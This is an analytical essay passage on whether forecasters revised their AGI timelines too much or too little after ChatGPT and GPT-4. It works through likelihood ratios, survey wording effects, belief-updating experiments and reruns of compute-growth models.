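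People with middling starting weights move furthest. A ratio of 3 moves the median by about one year from a starting weight of 1%, nine from 10%, eleven from 30% and five from 60%. Barnett noticed a similar pattern in December 2022. He saw almost everyone moving to earlier dates except people who already expected AI within 5 to 15 years and a few others, such as the economist Robin Hanson. If ChatGPT had simply excited everyone, the people who already had early dates should have moved too. But they may have had other reasons for not moving, and Barnett was reporting his impression and hadn't counted.

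Moderate evidence cannot explain some of the most striking changes of mind. *Language models surprised us* reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised several machine learning experts, and gives the example of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He had expected it to be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind", but now said that goals that had seemed unreachable were being met at an accelerating pace. Suppose someone gives A a weight of 1% and thinks the median wait under B is 300 years. A likelihood ratio of 10 shortens their overall median wait from 296 years to 258. That is a large revision in years, but they still expect AGI to be centuries away. To expect it within decades, they would need far stronger evidence or a new opinion about how hard the problem is without scaling.

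### Published revisions on the same scale

The example can also apply to forecasters who started with other dates. If both hypotheses' medians are multiplied by the same factor, a given likelihood ratio still shortens the remaining time by the same percentage. The table shows the likelihood ratio in favor of A that each published revision would require if evidence about scaling were its only cause.

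| Revision | Share of remaining time removed | Ratio needed from 10% on A | From 30% | From 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2022 to 2023 | about 25% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 36% | 6 | 3.5 | over 30 |
| Metaculus, stricter AGI, October 2022 to spring 2023 | 50% | 11 | 9 | impossible |

If forecasters started with a 30% weight on scaling being sufficient, Cotra's revision and the surveyed researchers' shift look moderate. The Metaculus crowd's revision requires evidence that was nine times as probable if scaling suffices as if it doesn't. These ratios depend on the shape of the forecast distribution. Cotra had put much of her probability in the 2030s, so a small move in her median meant a large change in her odds of TAI by 2036. If we measure her revision by that change, it requires a ratio of about 5 instead of 2.

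Nobody measured the true ratio, but the Persuasion Tournament gives a rough substitute. Its experts expected AGI 14 years sooner than its superforecasters did, and they assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual results on the four AI questions. If those related results count as one piece of evidence, someone undecided between the two groups should have multiplied the odds in the experts' favor by about 3. The two groups match A and B only roughly, and some of the results came well after GPT-4. Still, a ratio of about 3 is close to what the AI Impacts revision requires and well below what the Metaculus revision requires.

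Samotsvety's revision also needs a larger likelihood ratio. With a 19% weight on A, the two hypotheses give AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and 72% by 2100, close to the group's late-2022 forecast of 32% and 73%. Raising the weight to 65% gives 51% by 2042, which matches the chance implied by the group's January 2023 forecast, and about 61% by 2050, against the 63% the group published. The fit is worse for 2030 and 2100, where the example gives about 25% and 87% and the group gave 31% and 81%. Moving from 19% to 65% requires a likelihood ratio of about 8, although the odds of AGI by 2042 rose by a factor of only 2.2.

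Defenders can reply that forecasters learned about more than whether scaling works. Suppose, in the original example, that news of heavy investment also cuts the median wait under A from 13 years to 8. With the weights unchanged, the combined median moves from 2054 to 2050. If the models are also evidence for A with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined median moves to about 2037 or 2038. Together, the two pieces of news move the median slightly more than a ratio of 10 alone would, and they remove about half of the remaining time. The Metaculus and Samotsvety revisions therefore did not necessarily require extraordinary evidence about scaling, provided that the investment news justified cutting the wait under A by that much.

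Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, which would halve the computation needed for a given result in about two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten later put the actual rate at 200%, which halves it in about eight months. A forecaster who learned this would expect AGI much sooner if scaling is enough to produce it, but would not become more confident that scaling is enough.

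### The missing prior

No published forecast gives both a weight on scaling and separate dates for each of these two hypotheses. A defender of a revision can therefore look for a starting weight that makes it proportionate, and a critic can look for one that doesn't. The same drop in a median may be modest if the starting weight on scaling was 30% and impossible if it was 60%. Samotsvety's forecast doesn't establish what its members believed about scaling either, since other pairs of hypotheses could fit the same two probabilities.

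Cotra came closest to publishing such a prior with her 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work, although her dates under that premise were much later than A's. If evidence had made her certain of the premise, and TAI could not arrive in any other way, her chance of TAI by each date would have been multiplied by 1.25. Her new median would have been the date she had previously given a 40% chance. Linear interpolation between her 2020 figures puts that date at about 2046, four years before her old median. She moved her median by ten years in 2022, so greater confidence in scaling cannot account for most of that revision. She must also have changed the dates she expected if scaling worked, which fits her own explanation that she had lowered the bar for TAI and corrected the price of computation.

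Other forecasts include possibilities that neither A nor B covers. Samotsvety estimated that the chance of AGI by 2030 would be roughly a fifth higher without a conflict over Taiwan. Barnett's median of 2047 allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong. Without those, he would have weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039. A change of opinion about war or regulation can move a forecast by years, and that change should not be judged by the evidence about language models.

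### Revisions that came from reflection

Forecasters also changed their minds by thinking longer about what they already knew. Bayes' rule doesn't obviously cover this, because it describes someone who has already drawn every conclusion from the available evidence. A forecaster who notices an old mistake has no new evidence whose probability can be compared under the two hypotheses.

Carlsmith's forecast of AI risk contained a mistake of this kind. In an earlier report, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the relevant advanced systems by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the systems were built. Soon after releasing the report, he realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing such machines, and decided that 5% was too low.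 He could see the problem by comparing his own two estimates, without needing a new AI system.

Barnett made a similar correction to his timeline. Before ChatGPT, he had built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, and in hindsight he thought he should perhaps have trusted it. ChatGPT's release helped him take seriously a conclusion he had already reached. How far he should have moved depends on how wrong his earlier intuition was, which a likelihood ratio for ChatGPT can't measure.

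Forecasters can treat an argument as evidence by asking how likely they would be to find it convincing if AGI were near, and how likely if it were far off. Cotra did something like this when she included the results of her own thinking in her likelihood ratio of 3. But people who mostly talk to others with short timelines will hear many good arguments for short timelines whether or not AGI is near. Cotra wrote that in the two years before her revision she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very seldom that they were too short, although most people outside her circle would have said the opposite. Samotsvety's members discussed the same problem when they revised their forecast. Neither Cotra nor Samotsvety said how much they had discounted the arguments they heard.

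One critic found it suspicious that Cotra and Carlsmith had both revised in the direction opinion around them was moving, because reflection, like evidence, should not change forecasts in a predictable direction. The critic conceded that both revisions came before the largest shift in mood, which occurred when ChatGPT was released.

Defenders answer that correcting a mistake is part of forecasting well, and that a striking new model is a good occasion to look for one. Carlsmith warns against putting consistency with an old view ahead of being reasonable now, and advises people whose probabilities have changed greatly to say "oops". On this view, forecasters who moved further than the new evidence required did not necessarily overreact, because they may also have been correcting an earlier mistake. But this makes it harder to test whether the revisions were the right size, because that depends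 on how mistaken each forecaster was beforehand, which the published forecasts do not show.

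## The case that the revisions were too large

Many people paid little attention to AI until they tried ChatGPT. Critics think these people revised their timelines too much, because they saw several years of progress at once and judged how fast AI was advancing by how surprised they were. Defenders can reply that the revisions were an overdue correction.

Suppose someone last looked at language models in late 2019 and looks again in late 2022. If three years of progress feel like one year's worth, they will overestimate the pace by a factor of three. A goal 30 years away at the true pace will then seem ten years away. Someone who followed each model as it came out would see ChatGPT as one more step.

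The critics' argument is about salience, or how vivid and noticeable evidence is, which differs from how much it should change a belief. ChatGPT was highly salient because anyone could use it and it replied in fluent prose. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became an object of hype, lists recurring themes that include uncanny chatbots, a battle between technology giants, and talk of apocalypse or of a near-religious calling. None of these themes is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

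### Hanson and other sceptics

In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) replied to people "spooked" by ChatGPT. By his count, anxiety about automation has flared up roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, new demonstrations showed abilities that no machine had had before, and many people wrongly feared that machines would soon take over all human labour. He expects AI to transform the economy at some point in the next few centuries, reasoning from a long record of growth in which single innovations were nearly always tiny compared with the world economy. *AI risk, again* mostly addresses a narrower fear, that one small AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else, and it doesn't assess any published timeline.

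A record of false alarms is a good reason to start with a low probability that AGI is close, but the latest alarm can still be strong evidence. Suppose that, while AGI is far off, a three-year burst of impressive demonstrations comes every 30 years, so any given year has a 10% chance of falling within one. If AGI were close, that chance might be 60%. Seeing such demonstrations would then multiply by six the odds that AGI is close, raising a 5% probability to 24%. With these invented figures, someone who agreed with Hanson that the alarm was probably false should still make a large revision.

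A commenter on Leong's March 2023 post gave more technical reasons for doubt. The commenter predicted no AGI for ten years and a bubble like the dot-com boom, and expected deep learning to disappoint wherever huge datasets do not exist or mistakes do serious damage, as it had with self-driving cars. The commenter thought AGI was at least decades away and would need new concepts, several orders of magnitude more computing power, or both. A shortage of computing power alone would hardly justify a wait of several decades, because at the rates Cotra assumed in 2020, the cost of training a given model falls a thousandfold in about twelve years.

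*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The paper also reports its own mid-2024 survey, which asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. About 5% named hype and 3% named existential risk. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough should need very strong evidence before halving their estimate of the time remaining. But they could still expect researchers to find the missing ideas soon, and neither survey result includes a date for AGI.

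### Tasks and general questions in the AI Impacts surveys

The critics' best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys. Between summer 2022 and October 2023, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 specific tasks, 32 of which were worded identically in both surveys. The median dates for those 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of only 1.0 year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later.

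If ChatGPT had taught researchers that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, their dates for particular tasks should have moved too. Critics can explain the difference by how people answer the two kinds of question. Someone asked about folding laundry thinks about what a robot would have to do. Nobody can think through every human task at once, so a respondent asked about all of them may fall back on a general impression of AI, which ChatGPT had just changed.

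Other answers in the surveys support this reading. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016 and again in a later survey. The forecast date moved later for 15 of them and earlier for three, although the HLMI median moved 14 years earlier over the same period. The surveys also asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it, and 67% chose the second half in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. What they reported about the pace of AI in the areas they knew best therefore barely changed after ChatGPT, though one eventful year would have only a small effect on answers about a whole career.

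The gap between the one-year and thirteen-year shifts is weaker evidence of overreaction than it looks, because respondents already expected most of the tasks soon. In 2023 they gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years, and a date five years away cannot move thirteen years earlier. About 1.3 years also passed between the surveys. The table shows what a one-year shift means for three hypothetical tasks.

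| Question | Wait in summer 2022 | Wait in October 2023 | Revision, if no news means the same date | Revision, if no news means the same wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task five years away | 5 years | 2.7 years | 27% | 46% |
| Task eight years away | 8 years | 5.7 years | 15% | 29% |
| Task ten years away | 10 years | 7.7 years | 11% | 23% |
| HLMI | 37 years | 24 years | 36% | 35% |
| FAOL | about 141 years | 93 years | 34% | 34% |

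The last two columns give the share of the remaining time that the revision removed, under different assumptions about what respondents would have said in 2023 if they had learned nothing. If they would have repeated the date they gave in 2022, the task forecasts moved much less than the HLMI forecast, which gives the critics some support. If they would have repeated the number of years, as people should if they think a task has the same chance of being achieved every year, the difference between the task and HLMI revisions mostly disappears. Alexander found that respondents tend to give a similar number of years whenever anyone asks, which favours the second assumption.

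The task answers are also an odd standard for judging the others, because respondents gave future dates to tasks that AI could already do. The 2022 sample was only about a quarter the size of the 2023 one, so some of the 11 later dates may be noise. Grace and colleagues also estimated the wait in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated at the same rate. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

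### What the wording effects imply

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than ChatGPT's first year did, when the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer. In the 2023 survey, the median wait for HLMI was 17 years when respondents were asked for a number of years and 34 when they were asked for probabilities. The median forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) were about 70 years apart. Critics conclude that respondents have no settled opinion for evidence to change, so a change in mood could easily produce a 13-year shift.

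In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi thought that respondents could not have meant both their HLMI and FAOL dates. He took the HLMI date of 2047 as what researchers really thought and treated the FAOL date of 2116 as meaningless, except for comparison with other answers to the same wording. He also found that respondents gave a higher probability to a narrow event than to a broader one that contained it. Their median probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 10% specifically through loss of control over AI, but 5% from AI in general. One of his readers suspected that the answers expressed emotional affiliation with one camp or another.

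These inconsistencies make the level of any forecast doubtful, but they matter less for a change between two surveys that used the same wordings. In 2023, asking for probabilities produced the longer of the two median answers, 34 years, which was still below the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. That wording had also produced later dates in 2022, so its median must have fallen by more than three years. The shift was also statistically significant, but a significance test can't distinguish a shared response to evidence from a shared burst of excitement.

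O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for predictions at all. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that this framing undermines its findings and hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are. The objection applies equally to the later dates researchers gave in 2022 and the earlier dates they gave in 2023.

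### Experiments with weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues studied over-reaction using questions that have a correct answer. In their first experiment, in March 2021, a computer picked one of two decks with equal probability and drew a card from it. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held. They saw the card's suit and estimated the probability that the card came from each deck.

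One deck might have 202 diamonds among its 337 cards, and the other 202 spades. A diamond is then about 1.5 times as likely to come from the first deck, so by Bayes' rule there is a 60% chance that it did. The researchers varied the mix to produce 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to about 20. Each of the 500 participants answered 12 questions about a single card. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of either $100 or $10, and more accurate answers gave them better odds of receiving $100.

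Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but they didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong evidence. If the strength of evidence is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the average response fitted the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest cards as only about two-thirds as strong as they were. The table applies the curve to a forecaster who initially gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date.

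| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct new probability | Probability people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 22% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 27% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 43% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 71% | 57% |

Participants in the experiment over-reacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and under-reacted to stronger evidence. In the periods that included ChatGPT's release, the published AGI revisions multiplied the odds by between 1.7 and 2.2, very close to the point where participants made the smallest errors. If forecasters had received all their news at once and responded like these participants, they would have doubled their odds when the evidence justified multiplying them by about 2.1. On that assumption, the experiment gives almost no support to the claim that the revisions were too large.

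Forecasters received their news in many pieces, though. Ten small items that each have a true ratio of 1.05, such as a viral conversation or a rumour about the next model, should together multiply the odds by 1.6. A person who follows the curve for each item in turn will multiply them by 2.4. The errors build up like this only if most of the items point the same way, because over-reactions in opposite directions largely cancel. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people reacted less to three cards shown together than to a single card of the same total strength, so the errors may not compound as neatly as this calculation assumes.

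The same pattern appeared outside the card game. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a basket. They over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket says little about the result, and under-reacted in the fourth, when it says a lot. Prices in sports betting markets and in options on American shares moved too much when the outcome was still far off. In the last two weeks, the options prices moved by the right amount or too little. Most forecasters think AGI is far off, so by analogy they would over-react to an ordinary week's news. GPT-4 may have been much stronger news, and to the extent that it was, they would under-react to it.

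How people react to new information also depends on what they are trying to estimate. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants under-reacted to information when they used it to infer a hidden state of the world and over-reacted to the same information when they used it to revise a forecast of a future outcome. Forecasters can use GPT-4 to infer whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, which is a hidden state, or to revise the year of arrival directly. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises economic surveys in which over-reaction is more common at long horizons. People who just named a new year for AGI were therefore at greater risk of revising too far than people who reasoned through a model such as Cotra's.

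None of these experiments tested vividness. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people's rough estimates of the strength of evidence are right on average, and they say their theory does not cover systematically biased estimates. The salience argument depends on such a bias. Their model does suggest why a crowd might not correct it. People's errors partly cancel when they attend to different features of a piece of news, but not when everyone attends to the same striking feature and makes the same mistake. Experienced forecasters may also be less prone to such errors than online volunteers, since participants misjudged the cards less as they gained practice.

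### What the weaker Metaculus question asked

Metaculus's weaker AGI question offers a way to check forecasts against a fixed standard. A comment under Leong's post quotes the criteria, under which a single system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
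- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020 (a score of 600 in 2016), using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

GPT-4 gave forecasters new evidence on the second and third of these. It scored 87.5% on Winogrande and 700 on SAT mathematics, according to OpenAI's technical report. It provided little evidence about the game. The limit on SAT exams in the training data was a different kind of obstacle, because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which is likely to include old exams, and OpenAI did not disclose what GPT-4 had trained on.

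Forecasters who read the criteria carefully could still have made a revision this large. Suppose that before ChatGPT a forecaster gave the language criteria a 60% chance of being within reach by January 2026 and everything else, including the game, an independent 55% chance, for a combined probability of 33%. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, the combined probability rises to about 50%. The Metaculus forecast changed by roughly the same amount.

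The resulting date is harder to defend. A system must meet all four criteria, so the probability of meeting them together cannot exceed the probability of meeting the least likely one. A forecaster whose median was January 2026 had to believe there was at least a 50% chance that, within three years, a system able to pass the other tests would also master an old video game under a strict time limit. Developers had little commercial reason to pursue that combination, and the median later moved to 2028.

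Some people judged the question by its label, "weak AGI", instead of its criteria. One of Leong's readers asked in a comment why anyone still forecast weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another replied that the question covered only its four tests. A third pointed out that a system could pass the tests without doing anything transformative, such as automating scientific research, and that passing them matters only if it goes along with transformative abilities. These commenters may not have forecast the question themselves.

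The salience argument doesn't fit the timing well, because the weaker median fell furthest in spring 2022 and hardly moved in the first days after ChatGPT's release. General excitement may have made the 2023 forecast somewhat too early, but it doesn't explain most of the fall since early 2022.

### Social pressure

Forecasters may have revised too far because they influenced each other. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Cotra wrote that most of her social group had accepted short timelines at a gut level, which probably helped many of them justify building their careers around AI risk. Her own career choices also looked better under her new timelines than under her old ones. She was less curious than she thought she should be about objections from people who expected slower progress, and she spent most of her time imagining fast AI progress. She thought her revision might have brought her close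 to the median view among the people she saw most often.

Two people in such a group can overshoot even if neither reasons badly about AI. Suppose both read the same result and correctly give it a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each then hears that the other has moved to an earlier date and counts that as separate evidence of the same strength. Both multiply their odds by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, although they have seen only one result. With a third friend who does the same, the factor is about 3.4, which is as large as many of the published revisions. Cotra also described a pressure in the other direction, since a bigger revision would make her earlier forecast look less reasonable. She could not say how the two pressures balanced.

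Newcomers, who made up more than half of the weaker question's forecasters by spring 2023, could have caused the same drift on Metaculus. They might have predicted early dates out of excitement, but people looking carefully at AI for the first time would also have predicted early dates.

### Telling salience from late attention

Both explanations predict that people who had ignored AI would revise their timelines the most, so telling the explanations apart would require looking at what else those people did.

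If forecasters were late but correct in recognizing what language models can do, they should have moved their dates for writing code or answering questions a long way, and their dates for robots folding laundry or running a race much less. If they were reacting to excitement, they should have moved all their dates by about the same proportion. The overall average change of 1.0 year can't distinguish between these explanations, but anyone could compare the changes for each task, because Grace and colleagues recorded the dates in both years.

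A second test would hold the evidence fixed and change only how vivid it is. Researchers could give all the forecasters the same table of GPT-4's exam results, let some of them also talk to the model, and then ask everyone for a probability of AGI by 2040. If those who used the model gave much higher probabilities, and had learned nothing from it that the table left out, salience would explain the difference. It is hard to ensure that they learn nothing else, however. Barnett learned from using ChatGPT that he had been bad at writing prompts for its predecessors, which he could not have learned from a table of scores.

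The most practical way to test whether people overreacted is to watch how their forecasts change over time. People who reacted to novelty should first move to earlier dates than those who had followed AI all along, then drift back as chatbots become ordinary, whereas people who corrected an old mistake should end up near that group's dates and move with them. One of thezvi's readers predicted a similar reversal among researchers, with disillusion with language models making all the timelines in the next survey much longer. A later median would not be enough to show an overreaction, because a year without AGI or a run of disappointing models should also push dates back. People who were never surprised by ChatGPT would serve as the control group, since they would see the same disappointments without any novelty to wear off.

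## The case that the revisions were too small

Some critics think forecasters should have shortened their timelines further in 2022 and 2023. They point out that computing power and algorithms were improving much faster than the leading forecasting models assumed. They also suspect that forecasters waited to see better AI systems before accepting what those systems would imply, and revised their timelines in small steps to protect their reputations.

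### Assumed and measured growth

In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. He says they expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved by 200% a year (a factor of 3), not the 30% they had assumed.

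Alexander took these comparisons from John Crox, whose *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) checked Davidson's assumptions against data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also says models become three times cheaper to develop each year because of new training techniques and better data.

Epoch's figures for physical computation don't fit together exactly. Crox reports them as showing that spending on training grew about 2.6-fold a year and hardware became 35% more cost-effective each year. Together these imply that computation grew 3.5-fold a year, but Epoch's headline figure was 4.6. Alexander uses 3.6. Multiplying by 3 for better algorithms puts the growth in effective compute between 10.5-fold and 14-fold a year, and Crox settles on about 12.

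The assumed figure is less certain. Crox says Davidson's model had effective compute growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, not 3.6, and lists the settings behind that number. The share of world output going to chips rises by 19% a year, the share of chips going to AI training by 55%, and the world economy by 3%, so computation grows by a factor of 1.9. Better algorithms multiply that by roughly 1.25, for a total of about 2.4, and slow improvement in hardware accounts for the rest of the 2.5. On Crox's figures, algorithms account for a little over half of the error and computation for the remainder, while on Alexander's, algorithms account for about three-quarters.

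The time needed to close a gap in effective compute is

years = factors of ten in the gap ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth | Source of the figure | Gap of six factors of ten | Gap of eight | Gap of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Davidson's assumption, according to Crox | 15.1 years | 20.1 years | 25.1 years |
| 3.6 times | Cotra's and Davidson's assumption, according to Alexander | 10.8 years | 14.4 years | 18.0 years |
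| 10.7 times | Measured, according to Alexander | 5.8 years | 7.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 12 times | Measured, according to Crox | 5.6 years | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |

Crox describes the measured growth as five times faster than Davidson assumed, but that figure is the ratio of the yearly growth multiples. Because growth compounds, the time needed to close the gap falls by a factor of only 2.7.

### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

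GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the median requirement for AGI in Davidson's model was 10^36, a gap of about ten orders of magnitude. Growth of 12 times a year would close that gap by about the end of 2032, while growth of 2.5 times a year would take until 2049. Davidson's model gave a date earlier than 2049 because it also accounts for AI speeding up research and attracting investment.

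Crox changed the settings and ran the model again.

| Settings | Year in which AI could automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Measured growth | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Measured growth and lower requirement | late 2028 |

Crox's main estimate of around 2030 is based on scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035, most of which allow for slower growth as training becomes more expensive. Alexander attributes the 2030 result to Epoch's growth figures. But in Crox's breakdown, those figures move the date by only about five years, and reaching 2030 also requires lowering the estimate of the computation needed for AGI by a factor of 5,000. Crox calls the growth correction uncontroversial and the lower computation estimate more debatable.

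He derived the lower requirement from existing systems. He estimated that leading models of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson had estimated that going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times more effective compute, and in his model, going from 1% to 20% takes another factor of 100. Starting from 2.5%, effective compute would have to grow by a little over five factors of ten, to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

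The 2.5% is largely a judgement. Crox supports it with a test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, in which two models from late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts given four hours. He also cites interviews in which AI researchers said they expected automation to come mostly through software engineering. He admits that the figure is hard to ground in data, and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would substantially change the result.

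Forecasters in spring 2023 could not have used a test of models from late 2024. The fairest standard is therefore the run that corrects only growth, though even that relies partly on later data. It gives a date of late 2034, which is three years later than the October 2031 median on the stricter Metaculus question at the time and close to the 2036 median that Cotra gave in 2023. Metaculus users were forecasting an easier target, so the comparison doesn't show that they moved too far, but it gives little reason to think they should have moved further.

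The criticism is stronger against the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. In October 2023, their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence, a target much closer to Davidson's, was still 2047. If the chance of reaching it is the same every year, that median implies a 27% chance by late 2034. With no news since the 2022 survey, they would have given it about 19%, so they multiplied their odds by 1.6. To reach 50%, they would have had to multiply their odds by 4.4.

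### What forecasters could have known in 2023

A forecast can turn out wrong without the forecaster having made a mistake. Alexander notes that Epoch used data from 2020 to 2025, much of which did not exist when Cotra and Davidson wrote.

Cotra had some evidence that algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Alexander quotes her discussion of an older study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which a colleague of hers had read as implying a halving every 13 to 36 months, or gains of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. Cotra chose a rate near the bottom of that range. The next table shows how much the choice matters if computation grows at the measured 3.6 times a year.

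| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the figure | Growth in effective compute | Years to close a gap of ten factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra and Davidson | 4.7 times | 14.9 |
| 1.5 times | Crox's conservative scenario | 5.4 times | 13.7 |
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown | 6.1 times | 12.8 |
| 1.9 times | Fastest rate in the reading of Grace's study | 6.8 times | 12.0 |
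| 3 times | Epoch AI | 10.8 times | 9.7 |
| 10 times | Crox's suggestion if reasoning models speed up progress | 36 times | 6.4 |

Using Hernandez and Brown's estimate unadjusted would have shortened Cotra's timeline by about two years, while using Epoch's later figure shortens it by about five. So with the studies she cited, Cotra could have avoided less than half of her error about algorithmic progress. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find.

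Cotra's 2020 report also limited total algorithmic improvement by 2100 to between two and five further factors of ten, depending on the anchor. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they reach the lowest limit in just over four years. Correcting the yearly rate without raising the limit would have helped only briefly for some anchors, so a critic who says that a single wrong number made the forecast wrong is simplifying somewhat.

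By 2022, two warnings had given forecasters reason to put more probability on early dates, although neither provided the right number. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out that Cotra's conclusions depended heavily on a few inputs and that her forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

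One reader of Carlsmith's 2023 essay recalled another argument for later dates, made from about 2018 to 2021 and based on OpenAI's claim that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so people expected growth to stop and an AI winter to follow. The real doubling time was roughly 6 to 10 months, so computation could keep growing for longer. Each unit of computation also improved models more than the early scaling laws had implied. Someone who learned both facts in 2022 had a good reason, unrelated to ChatGPT, to shorten their timeline.

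The rate of algorithmic progress still isn't known precisely. Crox lists several problems with Epoch's estimate, including few data points, a mix of different tests, and no way to separate better algorithms from better training data. Some critics think the estimate confuses running existing models more efficiently with making new, larger models more capable, which would make it too high. The estimate could also be too low, because the transformer, the design behind current language models, has a bigger advantage over older designs at large scale than at small scale. Crox's scenarios use rates from 1.5 to 3 times a year, and he thinks reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might raise the rate to 10 times a year.

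### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

In his essay, Carlsmith makes a more general argument for revising early. He noticed that many people became more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4, although they had expected AI to improve. He argued that if they also expected the next model to make them more worried, they should already have been more worried.

His example concerns GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. Suppose you think it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But someone who imagines GPT-6 only in the abstract may guess that seeing a scary smart GPT-6 would bring their estimate to just 20%. Their probability today would then be 18%, and it would jump to 50% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, as they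 had thought likely.

Such a person would also accept bad bets. At 18%, they would agree to sell someone a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, and they expect it to be worth $20 in that case. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

The same arithmetic applies to timelines if "catastrophe" is replaced with "AGI by 2040". A forecaster who thinks a much better model is 80% likely within two years, and who would then give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, can't consistently give it 18% now. The arithmetic doesn't apply to median years, because even a coherent forecaster can expect their median to move in a known direction.

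Carlsmith's reason for trusting the later reaction applies less well to forecasts of arrival dates. He thinks people don't feel that a danger is real until they are close to it, much as young men who set off to war know they may see friends die but don't grasp what that means. That may be a good reason to defer to one's future fear of AI. But a forecast of an arrival date depends more on growth rates and remaining obstacles, which people can study from a distance, and being close to an impressive machine could distort it. Carlsmith accepts that people sometimes judge better from a distance. Someone with a phobia of flying, for example, knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, and shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand.

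He also accepts that people can sometimes reasonably expect their own estimates to rise. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You can be 80% sure that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and that your estimate will then rise to 10%. A forecaster could likewise expect to pass one more milestone on the way to AGI and become slightly more confident. But the estimate in the waterfall example should rise by only two percentage points, and someone who jumps to 50% on not seeing the sign had a faulty estimate either before or after.

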